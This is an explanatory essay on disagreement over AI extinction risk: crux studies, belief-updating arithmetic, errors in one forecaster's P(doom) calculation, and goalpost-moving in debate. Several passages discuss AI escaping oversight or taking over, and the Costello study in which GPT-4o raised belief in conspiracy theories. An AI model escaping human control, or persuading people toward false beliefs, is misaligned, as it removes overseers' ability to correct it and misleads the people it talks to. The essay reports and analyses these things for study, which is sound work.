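The best shared crux was the question about evaluators, which names METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or about 5 percent. Each person's own best question did little better. For the median concerned participant, it was worth about 5 percent as much as the oracle's answer, and for the median skeptic, about 10 percent.

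Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent, because a tenth of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. The skeptics did name events that would alarm them. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold if the answer to the evaluators' question turned out to be yes, but the median skeptic thought there was only a 1 percent chance of that.

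Apart from the opinions of their own peers, the two groups had none of their five best questions in common. A theoretical solution to alignment would relieve nearly all of the concerned group's worry but wouldn't change the skeptics' views, since they already had little faith in theoretical arguments. Six questions had no value to the median member of either group, including questions about economic growth and whether the US government would require testing before release. People who follow the AI debate spend a lot of time on topics like these, but winning an argument about them wouldn't have changed most participants' views on AI risk.

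Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would be moved most if superforecasters did, and concerned participants if well-known alignment researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect those they trust to change their minds only for a good reason, though some of it could be conformity. In either case, a good argument from a stranger is no substitute for seeing those people change their minds. Skeptics are unlikely to open a conversation by saying "I'll worry when other superforecasters do", though for some of them that would have been fairly accurate.

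One of the skeptics' favourite arguments was that killing literally everybody is very hard. The researchers also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which could leave billions alive. The median skeptic's answer was 1 percent, about ten times their median estimate for an existential catastrophe, so the argument accounted for some of their doubt. But the median concerned participant said 32 percent, so the two groups were still 31 points apart even when AI didn't have to kill everyone.

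The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human wellbeing, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from more general outlooks. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to other animals after humans appeared. If they are right, a general expectation about how fast things happen decided many skeptics' views, and that is hard to state as an objection to any step of the argument.

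The study has weaknesses as evidence about skeptics in general. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, and the skeptics had already been through a tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. Anyone easily persuaded by the usual arguments had probably changed their mind by then and no longer qualified. With eleven people on each side, most of the ranking of questions could be due to chance. The 2030 deadline also excluded any deciding reason that events won't test until after that date.

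The participants may not have known their own cruxes very well either. They answered the evaluators' question twice, with nearly the same wording each time. The median concerned participant's estimate would have fallen to 12 percent after a no when they had ten minutes to answer, and to 23 percent when they had about an hour. These researchers knew a lot about AI, and Tom's answers over coffee are unlikely to be more reliable.

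The study also dates from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and no later round of the same discussions seems to have taken place. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* went back to the 2022 tournament from which the skeptics came and checked forecasts on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the results gave neither group a reason to defer to the other. Both had underestimated AI progress. When the questions for 2030 are resolved, the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

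### Answering the reasons people give

The best evidence that people's stated reasons are more than pretexts, and that answering them can change minds, comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model since superseded. The researchers had instructed the model to answer the evidence some participants gave, while the others chatted with it about something unrelated.

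Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average among those whose evidence the model had answered, and the effect remained two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up doubting the theory. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such theories to satisfy emotional needs and that facts would hardly change their minds. For at least some believers, the reasons they gave must have been part of why they believed. Most still believed afterward, so either the answers didn't fully convince them or they had other reasons.

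Follow-up studies tried to find out why the conversations worked. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the effect survived most changes but disappeared when the model had to persuade people without using facts. Esther Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the believers weren't simply deferring to a machine. But in January 2026, Costello and another group of colleagues reported an experiment in which GPT-4o argued either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. So when a well-tailored answer changes a skeptic's mind, the new view isn't necessarily more accurate.

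Tailored answers would probably be less persuasive in a dispute about AI among informed people. Someone who believes that the moon landings were faked is usually relying on specific claims about photographs and flags, and may never have heard the answers to them. The main disagreements about AI concern machines that nobody has built. If facts were what persuaded people in Costello's experiments, an advocate has fewer of them to offer about AI, and an informed skeptic has probably met them already. The participants in the *Roots of Disagreement* study knew the answers to their own objections well enough to write them down.

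The Harvard survey fits this explanation, since newcomers changed their estimates more than experts did. Kestin and Soares found a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the size of the change, and the median estimate in the whole audience rose to 70 percent. However, nobody tailored the arguments to each listener. An experiment in which AI skeptics state their own reasons and receive individual answers would be easy to run, but no published study seems to have done this with people who know the field.

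Shapira's experience on Doom Debates, though anecdotal, also suggests that informed people are hard to persuade. The notes for *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a conversation between Shapira and two other hosts, list "why most guests never change their minds during debates" as a topic and mention one who did. Liam Robins's estimate also went up on the show. Guests come to defend a position in public against a host who disagrees, which makes it hard to admit a mistake, and Shapira might not hear about it if one of them had second thoughts a month later.

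A public debate may not reach a challenger's own view. At LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) defended the claim that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, and members of the audience took turns challenging him. The first, Igor, said he would make the best case he could for the opposite view. He argued that training such a system might need more power than the Earth can provide, and that human intelligence may already be close to the limit. Shapira answered only the first point. After less than three minutes, Igor said he didn't expect superintelligence before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 was soon by his definition, and the audience voted to bring on the next challenger. Nobody had asked Igor how likely he thought extinction was or what would change his mind.

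## What refuting one of several objections should do to a belief

Tom lost two arguments at the library and still thought that AI would not kill everybody. Arithmetic can partly settle whether that was reasonable. A person with several objections can keep the conclusion after one is refuted, but should then be less confident in it, and a simple model shows how much less.

### Objections that stand or fall separately

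Ruth thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction by 2100, and she has five objections. They are that AGI won't arrive this century, that machines can't get far beyond human ability, that engineers will align whatever they build, that people will notice a dangerous system in time and shut it down, and that a machine that took over would leave people alive. She gives each objection an even chance of being correct.

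As Ruth sees it, any one of the five would be enough for humanity to survive, so extinction requires all five to be wrong. Suppose they are independent objections, meaning that the failure of one says nothing about whether the others hold. The chance that all five are wrong is then a half multiplied by itself five times, which is 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent. With n independent objections that each have probability q of being correct, the general formula is:

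P(doom) = (1 − q)ⁿ

Now Nora refutes the first objection so thoroughly that Ruth gives it no chance of being right. Four objections are left, and P(doom) rises to 1 in 16, or 6.3 percent. A second complete refutation raises it to 12.5 percent, a third to 25 percent and a fourth to 50 percent.

Ruth can therefore lose three arguments outright and still reasonably think that extinction is unlikely. Nora would be wrong to call her stubborn for that. But Ruth's estimate should have risen from 3 percent to 25 percent. Someone who might leave the subject to others at 3 percent ought to be quite frightened at 25.

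Nora may also misjudge how well she is doing. Each refutation doubles Ruth's estimate, but the first adds only three percentage points and the fourth adds 25. Nora might give up after the first because Ruth has hardly moved, even though her argument worked.

Ruth's estimate doubles because she gave the objection a 50 percent chance of being right. Completely refuting an objection with probability q multiplies P(doom) by 1/(1 − q), so her estimate would rise tenfold if she had been 90 percent sure of the objection, but only by about a ninth if she had given it 10 percent. A skeptic who loses three objections and barely changes her estimate may therefore be consistent, but only if she had given those three low probabilities. Refutations are also rarely complete. If Nora only talks Ruth down from 50 percent to 30 percent on the first objection, P(doom) rises from 3.1 percent to 4.4 percent.

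Once all five of Ruth's objections are refuted, the model puts P(doom) at 100 percent, which is absurd. This happens because she assumed that nothing else could save humanity. A sensible list has one more entry, for reasons that nobody has thought of yet. If Ruth gives that entry an even chance too, her P(doom) starts at 1.6 percent and rises to 50 percent once the five named objections are refuted.

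### Objections with a common source

Ruth's objections probably aren't independent, since the same person thought all of them plausible. Suppose her judgment about AI is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, each objection has a 90 percent chance of being right, and if it is bad, each has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, each objection still has a 50 percent chance of being right, which is the average of the two.

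The chance that all five are wrong is now very different. With good judgment it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With bad judgment it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Since the two cases are equally likely, Ruth has to average them:

P(doom) = ½ × 0.1⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ = 29.5 percent

Her confidence in each objection is the same as before, but her P(doom) is more than nine times as high.

Nora then refutes one objection. Ruth had a 90 percent chance of being wrong about it if her judgment was bad and a 10 percent chance if her judgment was good. The refutation is nine times as likely in the first case, so the odds that her judgment is bad go from even to nine to one, a probability of 90 percent. With four objections left:

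P(doom) = 0.1 × 0.1⁴ + 0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 59 percent

The probability that each of the four undiscussed objections is correct also fell after Nora spoke, from 50 percent to 18 percent. Each now has a 10 percent chance of coming from good judgment and a 90 percent chance of coming from bad judgment, so the probability that it is correct is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

| Objections refuted | P(doom), independent | P(doom), common source | Chance that each remaining objection is right, common source |
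|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 29.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 59% | 18% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 72% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 81% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The first refutation doubles P(doom) in both columns. Extinction requires the first objection to be wrong, so when Ruth learns that it is wrong, she has to divide her old P(doom) by the probability she had given to its being wrong, however the objections are connected. The connection affects her initial P(doom) and how much she should trust the remaining objections. It also makes later refutations raise P(doom) by a smaller factor, because she already thinks the objections they remove are less likely to be right.

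The assumption that Ruth's judgment is either 90 or 10 percent reliable is extreme. With 75 and 25 percent instead, she starts at 11.9 percent, one refutation takes her to 23.8 percent, and her confidence in each undiscussed objection falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. Nobody has measured which version is closest for real skeptics. Field's survey found modest correlations between objections, but correlations between beliefs across people don't show how often one person's errors go together.

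The common source can also be a belief about the world, such as the view that AI is only a tool. Evidence against that belief weakens every objection that rests on it. Other evidence weakens one objection and strengthens another. If AI systems turn out to be excellent researchers, Ruth should be less confident that AGI is far away, but she may reasonably become more hopeful that AI will help engineers with alignment. She can find out how her objections are connected by supposing that she is wrong about one and asking whether she would still believe the next one as much.

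### Counting the same reasons twice

After Nora's first refutation, Ruth may well say, "Fine, but I still have four good reasons." She does, and if the objections are independent, the refutation doesn't weaken the other four. But she already counted them when she arrived at 3.1 percent, so they can't also be a reason to stay there.

Yudkowsky described this mistake in a 2007 essay, "One Argument Against an Army", in which the country of Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of causing meteor strikes on Freedonian cities. A believer in this theory cites as evidence that the meteors fell near the Sylvanian border, that the Sylvanian stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and that the Sylvanian ambassador muttered about heavenly vengeance. When somebody points out that Sylvania does a great deal of trade with Freedonia, the believer recites the three pieces of evidence, decides that three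 arguments outweigh one, and goes on believing. The believer does the same when somebody else points out that Sylvania has no space programme. After enough of these exchanges the believer is surer than ever, although every new argument has counted against the belief.

Suppose the believer starts with even odds and each of the three pieces of evidence triples them, so that the odds against Sylvania are 27 to 1. Each counterargument should cut the odds to a third, to 9 to 1 after the point about trade and then 3 to 1 after the point about the space programme. A believer who counts the three original pieces of evidence again after each counterargument instead gets 243 to 1 and then 2,187 to 1.

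When someone asks Ruth, "Then why do you still think so?", the question is fair, and she can reasonably answer with her four surviving objections. She goes wrong only if she leaves her estimate unchanged. Advocates can make the same mistake. When an alignment technique works better than Nora expected, she can remind herself of the race between companies, the difficulty of testing and her other worries, and end up no more hopeful than before.

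### Four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues use this kind of calculation for their four ways of surviving, with one difference that solves much of the problem of common sources. They call it a "Swiss cheese" model, after a way of thinking about accidents in which each safeguard is a slice and a disaster has to pass through a hole in every one. Their four slices are a scientific barrier, a ban, alignment, and oversight (detecting and disabling dangerous machines).

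Cappelen and colleagues compare this to a game with four weighted coins. Humanity flips them one at a time and survives if any coin lands heads. Four tails mean destruction, which here includes near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy, at any time in the next few thousand years. They work out the chance of destruction for several imaginary people.

| | Scientific barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
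|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Each percentage is the chance that a layer works *given that every earlier layer has failed*. If Ruth writes her common-source estimates this way, she gets 50, 18, 11, 10 and 10 percent for her five objections. Multiplying the chances of failure gives 29.5 percent again, without mentioning her judgment. Refuting the first layer then changes only one number. If the moderate optimist learns that there is no scientific barrier, P(doom) rises from 6.25 to 12.5 percent, and the other three figures stay the same because they were already estimates for a world without a barrier.

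When people fill in the later figures, they can easily forget that each one is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. To write 50 percent beside oversight, the moderate optimist has to imagine a world in which science put up no barrier, governments failed to agree on a ban, and some extremely powerful machines have goals that would destroy humanity. The optimist then has to believe that people in that world would have an even chance of catching and disabling such machines for thousands of years. Someone who wrote 50 percent because oversight sounds about as promising as the other layers has not estimated that chance.

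Cappelen and colleagues say the difficulties facing each way of surviving are structurally independent, but they acknowledge some overlap between alignment and oversight. Machines in strategic conflict with people would be hard to align and to control. Alignment and oversight also both depend on fallible safeguards that would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. A skeptic who loses faith in alignment for one of these reasons should trust oversight less too.

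They also use the model to show how much confidence a low P(doom) requires. Suppose a skeptic gives an 80 percent chance that a barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep P(doom) below 5 percent, the skeptic must also be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful. Many people would readily give the first number without noticing that they also need the second.

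Small disagreements about each layer also grow when people multiply the chances together. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of working, and their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. (The preprint mistakenly applies that factor to the chance of survival, which is 99.99 percent for the optimist and 34 percent for the pessimist, a factor of about three.) Two people could think they nearly agree about one layer and still be far apart on the conclusion.

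### How long can the list get?

Ruth needed five objections with even chances to get down to 3 percent, but a larger number of weaker objections can have the same effect. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania says he had always found the arguments for doom somewhat compelling but also felt they were wrong. He allows that this could be motivated reasoning, since he would hate to drop his other interests for a narrow technical problem. But he explains his reaction by arguing that people should judge the skeptics' arguments as a whole, not by their average quality. He lists eight reasons why AI might not kill everyone and combines their probabilities.

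Several independent objections can together make a strong case even if each is probably wrong. Suppose a skeptic has eight, each with a one-in-four chance of being right, and needs only one of them to be right. That leaves a P(doom) of 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent, which is the chance that all eight are wrong. An advocate could correctly call each objection improbable and still be wrong to conclude that the skeptic has no case.

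The obvious complaint is that this method pushes P(doom) towards zero as the list of reasons grows, even though a longer list doesn't make the world any safer. Twenty reasons with a 10 percent chance each of being right leave a P(doom) of 12 percent. Forty leave 1.5 percent, and forty would be easy to think of.

One problem is that some of the skeptic's reasons repeat each other. "The company will test it", "regulators will inspect it" and "somebody will notice that it's behaving oddly" all express the hope that someone will catch the problem. If that hope has an even chance of being right, counting it as three independent reasons lowers P(doom) to 12.5 percent when it should be 50. More generally, all the reasons may fail together. If there is a 5 percent chance that the skeptic's whole picture of AI is wrong in a way that defeats every reason drawn from it, including future ones, then P(doom)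 can't fall below 5 percent, however many reasons the skeptic adds.

Advocates use a similar trick when they try to persuade people by listing all the ways AI could kill everyone. Several reasons for survival can be true at once, but humanity can die out only once, so adding engineered diseases to a list that already includes nuclear war may only divide the same P(doom) into smaller parts. Risk does accumulate when people have to survive it repeatedly, which is one of Cappelen and colleagues' arguments against relying on oversight. If AI systems have a 0.1 percent chance of escaping control each year, people have only a 37 percent chance of keeping control for a thousand years.

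In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance of surviving each one, and multiplied to get about 2 percent. Trump won. One upset doesn't refute a 2 percent forecast, but the even chances were doubtful anyway, because a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start and deserves better than even odds on the sixth. Yudkowsky calls the failure to raise those later odds the multiple-stage fallacy. Ruth makes the same mistake if she imagines a machine that has got past four of her objections and still gives the fifth an even chance of stopping it. People also make the opposite mistake and forget that an argument with many steps needs every step to hold, so multiplying is still better than going by how convincing the story sounds.

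### Liam Robins's calculation

Liam Robins, the mathematics student who rode the Doom Train, has published enough of his figures to show which of his beliefs most affected his P(doom). In June 2025 he put it at 30.63 percent by 2040, based on the eleven claims alone. The table gives the probability he assigned to each claim, and what his P(doom) would have been if someone had persuaded him that the claim was certainly false.

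| Claim | Robins's probability, June 2025 | P(doom) if he gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 36% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 31% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 31% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 37% |
| 5 and 6. People will stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 35% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 44% |
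| 8. Superalignment is tractable | 20% | 34% |
| 9. Superalignment will bring peace | 80% | 79% |
| 10. Unaligned ASI will spare us | 1% | 31% |

Robins treated claim 6 as a repeat of claim 5 and gave no figure for claim 11, the one about bad epistemology.

If every claim were simply another way to survive, he could have multiplied the chances that each was wrong, as Ruth did. Leaving out claim 9, that gives 18.5 percent, well short of 30.63. Claim 9 is different because it only matters once people have an AI that does what they want. Robins combined the claims in a flowchart, and his published totals fit one that works like this:

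1. If claim 1 or claim 2 is true, humanity is safe.
2. Otherwise, if claim 3, 4, 7 or 8 is true, the AI itself is not the danger, and what matters is what people do with it. They have an 80 percent chance of peace and a 20 percent chance of doom.
3. If all four of those claims are false, a misaligned AI tries to take over. People have a 20 percent chance of stopping it. If they fail, it has a 1 percent chance of sparing them.

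The third step adds 18.5 percentage points to Robins's original P(doom), and the second adds 12.2. Roughly two-fifths of that estimate therefore came from cases in which the AI caused no trouble of its own and people misused it or fought over it. The same steps also reproduce the totals of 37.5 and 42.22 percent that he reached later with different inputs.

This is why claim 9 stands out in the table. Most of his hope depended on things going well after someone had solved the technical problem, and he said he had only a rough feeling that they would. In the recorded debate, he and Shapira spent about ten minutes on whether intelligence leads to moral goodness and about three on whether aligned superintelligence would bring peace.

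Robins then adjusted his estimate of 30.63 percent because he thought that a calculation based only on the claims ignored some outside evidence. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. This lowered his P(doom) to 2.76 percent. However strong or weak these three reasons are, he combined them with his first estimate in the wrong way.

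Robins called the three numbers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how likely some evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. A factor of 0.2 means that the evidence is a fifth as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds of the claim, but Robins multiplied the probability. With a factor of 2, his method would turn a probability of 60 percent into 120 percent.

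The correct calculation uses odds. A probability of 30.63 percent corresponds to odds of 0.3063 to 0.6937, or 0.44 to 1. The three factors multiply to 0.09, which brings the odds to 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8 percent.

An error of one percentage point hardly matters when everyone is guessing. But Robins's method also capped his estimate at 9 percent, because it multiplied a probability by 0.09. Even an opponent who refuted all eleven claims could not have moved him above that. If somebody had persuaded him that claim 9 was false, his first estimate would have risen to 79 percent. His method would then have given 7 percent, while the correct one gives 26.

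Before Robins appeared on Doom Debates that summer, he lowered claim 7 to 25 percent after reading new research by Anthropic on misaligned AI agents. His estimate from the claims was now 37.5 percent, which the factors reduced to 3.4 percent. During the debate he told Shapira that a good argument could plausibly lower his probability for moral goodness from 30 percent to 20 or even 15, though he wanted to hear from someone who believed the claim before settling on a number. Shapira was delighted and said it was probably the first time a guest had agreed to change a probability significantly.

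That change had little effect on P(doom). If the probabilities are simply multiplied, lowering the claim's probability from 30 percent to 15 raises P(doom) by about a fifth, because the chance that the claim is wrong rises from 70 percent to 85. In the flowchart, P(doom) rises less, from 37.5 percent to 42, because some of the probability removed from claim 4 was already leading to doom through human misuse. After the three factors are applied, Robins's estimate would have risen from 3.4 percent to 3.8.

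Robins changed his estimate because of the discussion of the factors. Shapira cited a respected forecasting group that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32 percent, and he read out endorsements of MIRI's book by former national security officials. Robins raised the three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.224. Multiplying that by 37.5 percent gives about 8 percent, the figure he announced. His concession about moral goodness doesn't seem to have entered the calculation. Had he included it, he would have said 9 percent. If he had used odds instead of probabilities, the new factors alone would have taken him from 5 percent to 12 percent.

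Shapira had warned at the start that multiplying the stops was a rough approximation, and he made a similar complaint about the factors. He said Robins had chosen three that all lowered his estimate, and anyone could think of others that would raise it, such as the fact that mass extinctions have happened on Earth before. Robins denied picking his factors to get a comfortable answer, but his gut feeling before the revisions was also 3 percent. He said the factors had been behind that feeling all along.

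The factors probably overlap as well. The skeptical superforecasters in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they may already have accounted for humanity's record of survival in their low estimates. If so, Robins counted that record twice, in the factor of 0.75 and again in the factor of 0.2. Dropping the 0.75 would raise the corrected June estimate from 3.8 to 5 percent.

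A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins called his use of the factors "completely wrong". He discarded two of them and now takes a weighted average of his own estimate and a superforecaster one. His own estimate, from the claims, is 42.22 percent. For the other he uses 0.88 percent, the median superforecaster's probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and he gives it 60 percent of the weight:

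0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42 percent

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* revises three of the stops in light of the year's news. It lowers the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15 percent to 5 and the chance that intelligence yields moral goodness from 30 percent to 15. It raises the chance that people will stop a misaligned AGI from 20 percent to 30, because several alarming but limited incidents had made companies and politicians pay attention. With the old factors, these changes would have raised his total from 3.4 percent to 3.8. The rest of the increase came from the change of method. Under the new method, a refutation that adds ten points to his own estimate adds four to his total, which can't exceed about 40 percent.

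Robins still trusts the superforecasters more than himself, but he told Shapira that he would trust them less if he discovered that a third of them thought AGI was far away, a third thought it would be aligned by default, and a third thought engineers would align it with enough effort. Suppose three forecasters divide this way, each giving a different objection a 90 percent chance of being right and the other two 10 percent each. If the objections are independent, each forecaster's P(doom) is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 percent, so they seem to agree completely. But on average they give each objection only a 37 percent chance of being right, and if Robins adopted those averages, his P(doom) would be 25 percent. He would have to decide whether to trust the forecasters' conclusion or their opinions of one another's reasons.

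## Changing objections: when it is sound and when it moves the goalposts

Once three of her objections have failed, Ruth has to raise a fourth to keep defending her view, and Nora may well feel cheated when she does. The usual accusation is that Ruth is moving the goalposts. Strictly, that means changing what would count as a satisfactory answer after someone has answered, without saying so. In practice, people accuse a losing opponent of it for almost any change of subject.

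Suppose Colin says that no AI can plan a week's work by itself, and that he would start to worry if he saw one do it. His friend Anna shows him one doing it. He could respond in several ways:

| What Colin does | What he says |
|---|---|
| Moves the goalposts | "A week is nothing. It would have to plan a whole year." |
| Falls back on a reason he already held | "Then I was wrong about planning. But I've always thought it would have no motive to hurt us." |
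| Weakens his claim openly | "I take that back. All I'd say now is that it plans worse than people do." |
| Weakens his claim silently | "Like I said, it doesn't plan as well as a person." |
| Returns to a refuted point | Half an hour later: "And don't forget that it can't plan." |

Only the demand for a year's plan changes the test. If Colin admits that he was wrong about planning, Anna has no reason to complain, whether he then raises an objection about motives or keeps a weaker claim. But she does if he pretends that the weaker claim was his original one, because he is denying that he said what she refuted. If he later repeats that AI can't plan, she has to refute it again.

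Asking for more evidence can be proper. If Anna had written most of the week's plan into her instructions, the demonstration never met Colin's test. A test can also turn out to be bad. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do little else. Many people had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play at that level, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test, as long as anyone who had proposed it said so.

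Some standards are unfair from the start. A LessWrong glossary entry by Pw201, *Logical Rudeness*, gives the example of a person who ignores all the fossils biologists have dug up and will accept only a videotape of evolution happening. The equivalent for AI would be to accept no evidence of danger except a machine that has already killed most of humanity.

### Logical rudeness

Yudkowsky described several of these moves in *Logical Rudeness* (2010). He had been talking to someone who claimed to be building AGI within five years but was putting no effort into Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term at the time for AI that is safe and well disposed towards people. The person argued that all AIs are automatically ethical. When Yudkowsky seemed to be making headway against that, the person said that Friendly AI was clearly too hard anyway, since the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) hadn't solved it. When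 Yudkowsky made headway against that too, the person went back to saying that all AIs are ethical.

Yudkowsky was frustrated by a single switch between calling AI safety work unnecessary and calling it hopeless, and he thought that switching back and forth was "downright logically rude", however polite the speaker's tone. He conceded that it may be hard to find an outright error of logic in doing so. Both claims can belong to one respectable argument. Either AIs will be ethical anyway, so safety work is unnecessary, or they won't be and nobody can make them so, in which case it is hopeless. Someone who believes this can move between the two claims as often as the discussion requires.

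The second half of this argument doesn't support its conclusion. If AIs aren't automatically ethical and nobody knows how to make them ethical, that may excuse a person from working on Friendly AI, but it is an excellent reason not to build AGI in five years. Switching between the two claims may have hidden this, since neither was discussed long enough for anybody to ask what followed from it.

*Logical Rudeness* also describes people who weaken a claim without saying so. Some first suggested that the institute's mission was unnecessary or impossible. When Yudkowsky argued back, they said they still gave it a 10 percent chance of being necessary, which was enough to justify funding it. He thought 10 percent was the wrong number and had not been defending his funding, but they seemed hurt when he kept disputing the estimate. Here too he saw no outright fallacy unless someone made the strong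 claim and defended the weak one in the same argument. He asked that people either acknowledge a successful counterargument or keep defending the point.

The term comes from the philosopher Peter Suber, whose essay *Logical rudeness* (1987) was about a different problem, theories that give their believers a reason to dismiss critics. In *Discovering Logical Rudeness*, Mark Pilgrim, a former student of his, gives the extreme example of a philosophy that regards thinking itself as a disease. Anyone who argues against it has to think, and so displays another symptom. Pilgrim contrasts this with Kant, who believed he had worked everything out but whose system left other philosophers free to argue with him, which they did.

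In a passage that Pw201 quotes, Suber describes people who treat criticism as "behavior to be explained rather than answered". Both sides of the dispute about AI do this. A skeptic may say that people who fear AI have lost their religion and needed a new apocalypse. An advocate may say that skeptics can't bear to think about their own deaths. Either remark could be true of some people, but neither bears on whether AI is dangerous.

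Someone who is rude in Suber's sense can give every critic the same dismissal indefinitely, while the person in Yudkowsky's example had no theory about critics and just kept changing objections. Neither answers criticism on its merits. Suber held that such evasion lets a believer avoid giving in but doesn't protect the theory from refutation. He also held that rude theories aren't necessarily false, and that ignoring a critic because he is rude is itself rude. So an advocate who catches a skeptic dodging still has to show that the skeptic is wrong.

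### The case for bringing up another reason

The argument that skeptics may change objections has three premises:

1. A belief can rest on several reasons.
2. A speaker can state only one of them at a time.
3. Losing one reason need not overturn the belief.

So a speaker who loses one reason may keep the belief and give another. All three premises are true, but they don't justify every such switch. Beliefs can rest on several reasons, but this speaker may not have had a second one before losing the first. A speaker who can state only one reason at a time can still say at the start that there are four and which matters most. And a belief that survives the loss of a reason should still become weaker, as Ruth's did.

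In the comments on Scott Alexander's 2025 essay "'But' vs. 'Yes, But'", on his blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader imagined believing something for 100 reasons. He would expect ten of them to be wrong and would stand by his conclusion as long as fifty held. He would begin by listing ten, and whenever somebody refuted one, he would supply another from the remaining ninety. He asked how he could do this in a way that comes across as good faith.

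Several people replied that he couldn't, or that he should pick his best reason and withdraw gracefully if it failed. Another suggested he explain the procedure beforehand, so everyone would know he would never change his mind. The most useful answer was that losing one of ten reasons should hardly trouble him, but losing all ten should make him doubt the other ninety. He should then admit the ten were wrong, offer ten more, and promise to reconsider if those failed too.

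Some arithmetic supports that answer. If each reason independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a given ten are all wrong is one in ten billion. Someone whose ten reasons all fail should therefore conclude that they were much worse than he thought. He can learn very little from a single failure, particularly if his opponent chose which reason to attack, since opponents pick the weakest.

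Another of the blog's readers distinguished between a chain of logic, where one broken link is fatal, and a "thicket" of evidence. As an example of a thicket, suppose you think Alice is Bob's mother because they both have red hair, his school lists her as his mother, and she posted a photograph of herself in a hospital bed with a newborn called Bob. If you discover that she dyes her hair, she is still almost certainly his mother. The case for AI extinction risk is mostly a chain, so one good objection is enough to defeat it. This makes a skeptic's doubts more like a thicket, since a skeptic who loses one objection can fall back on the others. Skeptics will therefore probably change objections more often than advocates change arguments, even if both are equally honest.

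### Objections that contradict each other

In American federal courts, a defendant may state as many separate defences as he has, even if they are inconsistent. Lawyers call this pleading in the alternative and do it openly, though people complain about it in conversation. The Texas lawyer Richard Haynes used to illustrate it with a man whose neighbour sues him over a dog bite. The man pleads that his dog doesn't bite, that it was tied up that night, that he doesn't believe anyone was bitten, and that he doesn't have a dog.

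Courts allow this partly because the defendant has to reply before he has seen all the evidence, the other side has the burden of proof, and he may lose the right to rely on a defence he leaves out. But he generally has to put his alternatives in writing near the beginning, and most arguments about AI have no such requirement. The neighbour therefore knows from the start that there may be no dog, and doesn't find out after an hour of arguing about the rope.

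Sigmund Freud told a similar story about a man whose neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle with a hole in it. The man says that he returned it undamaged, that it already had the hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it at all. Freud pointed out that any one of these defences would clear him. Together they are absurd, because the man knows whether he borrowed the kettle, yet he claims both that he did and that he didn't. A lawyer who didn't know what had happened could reasonably keep all three possibilities open until the evidence came in.

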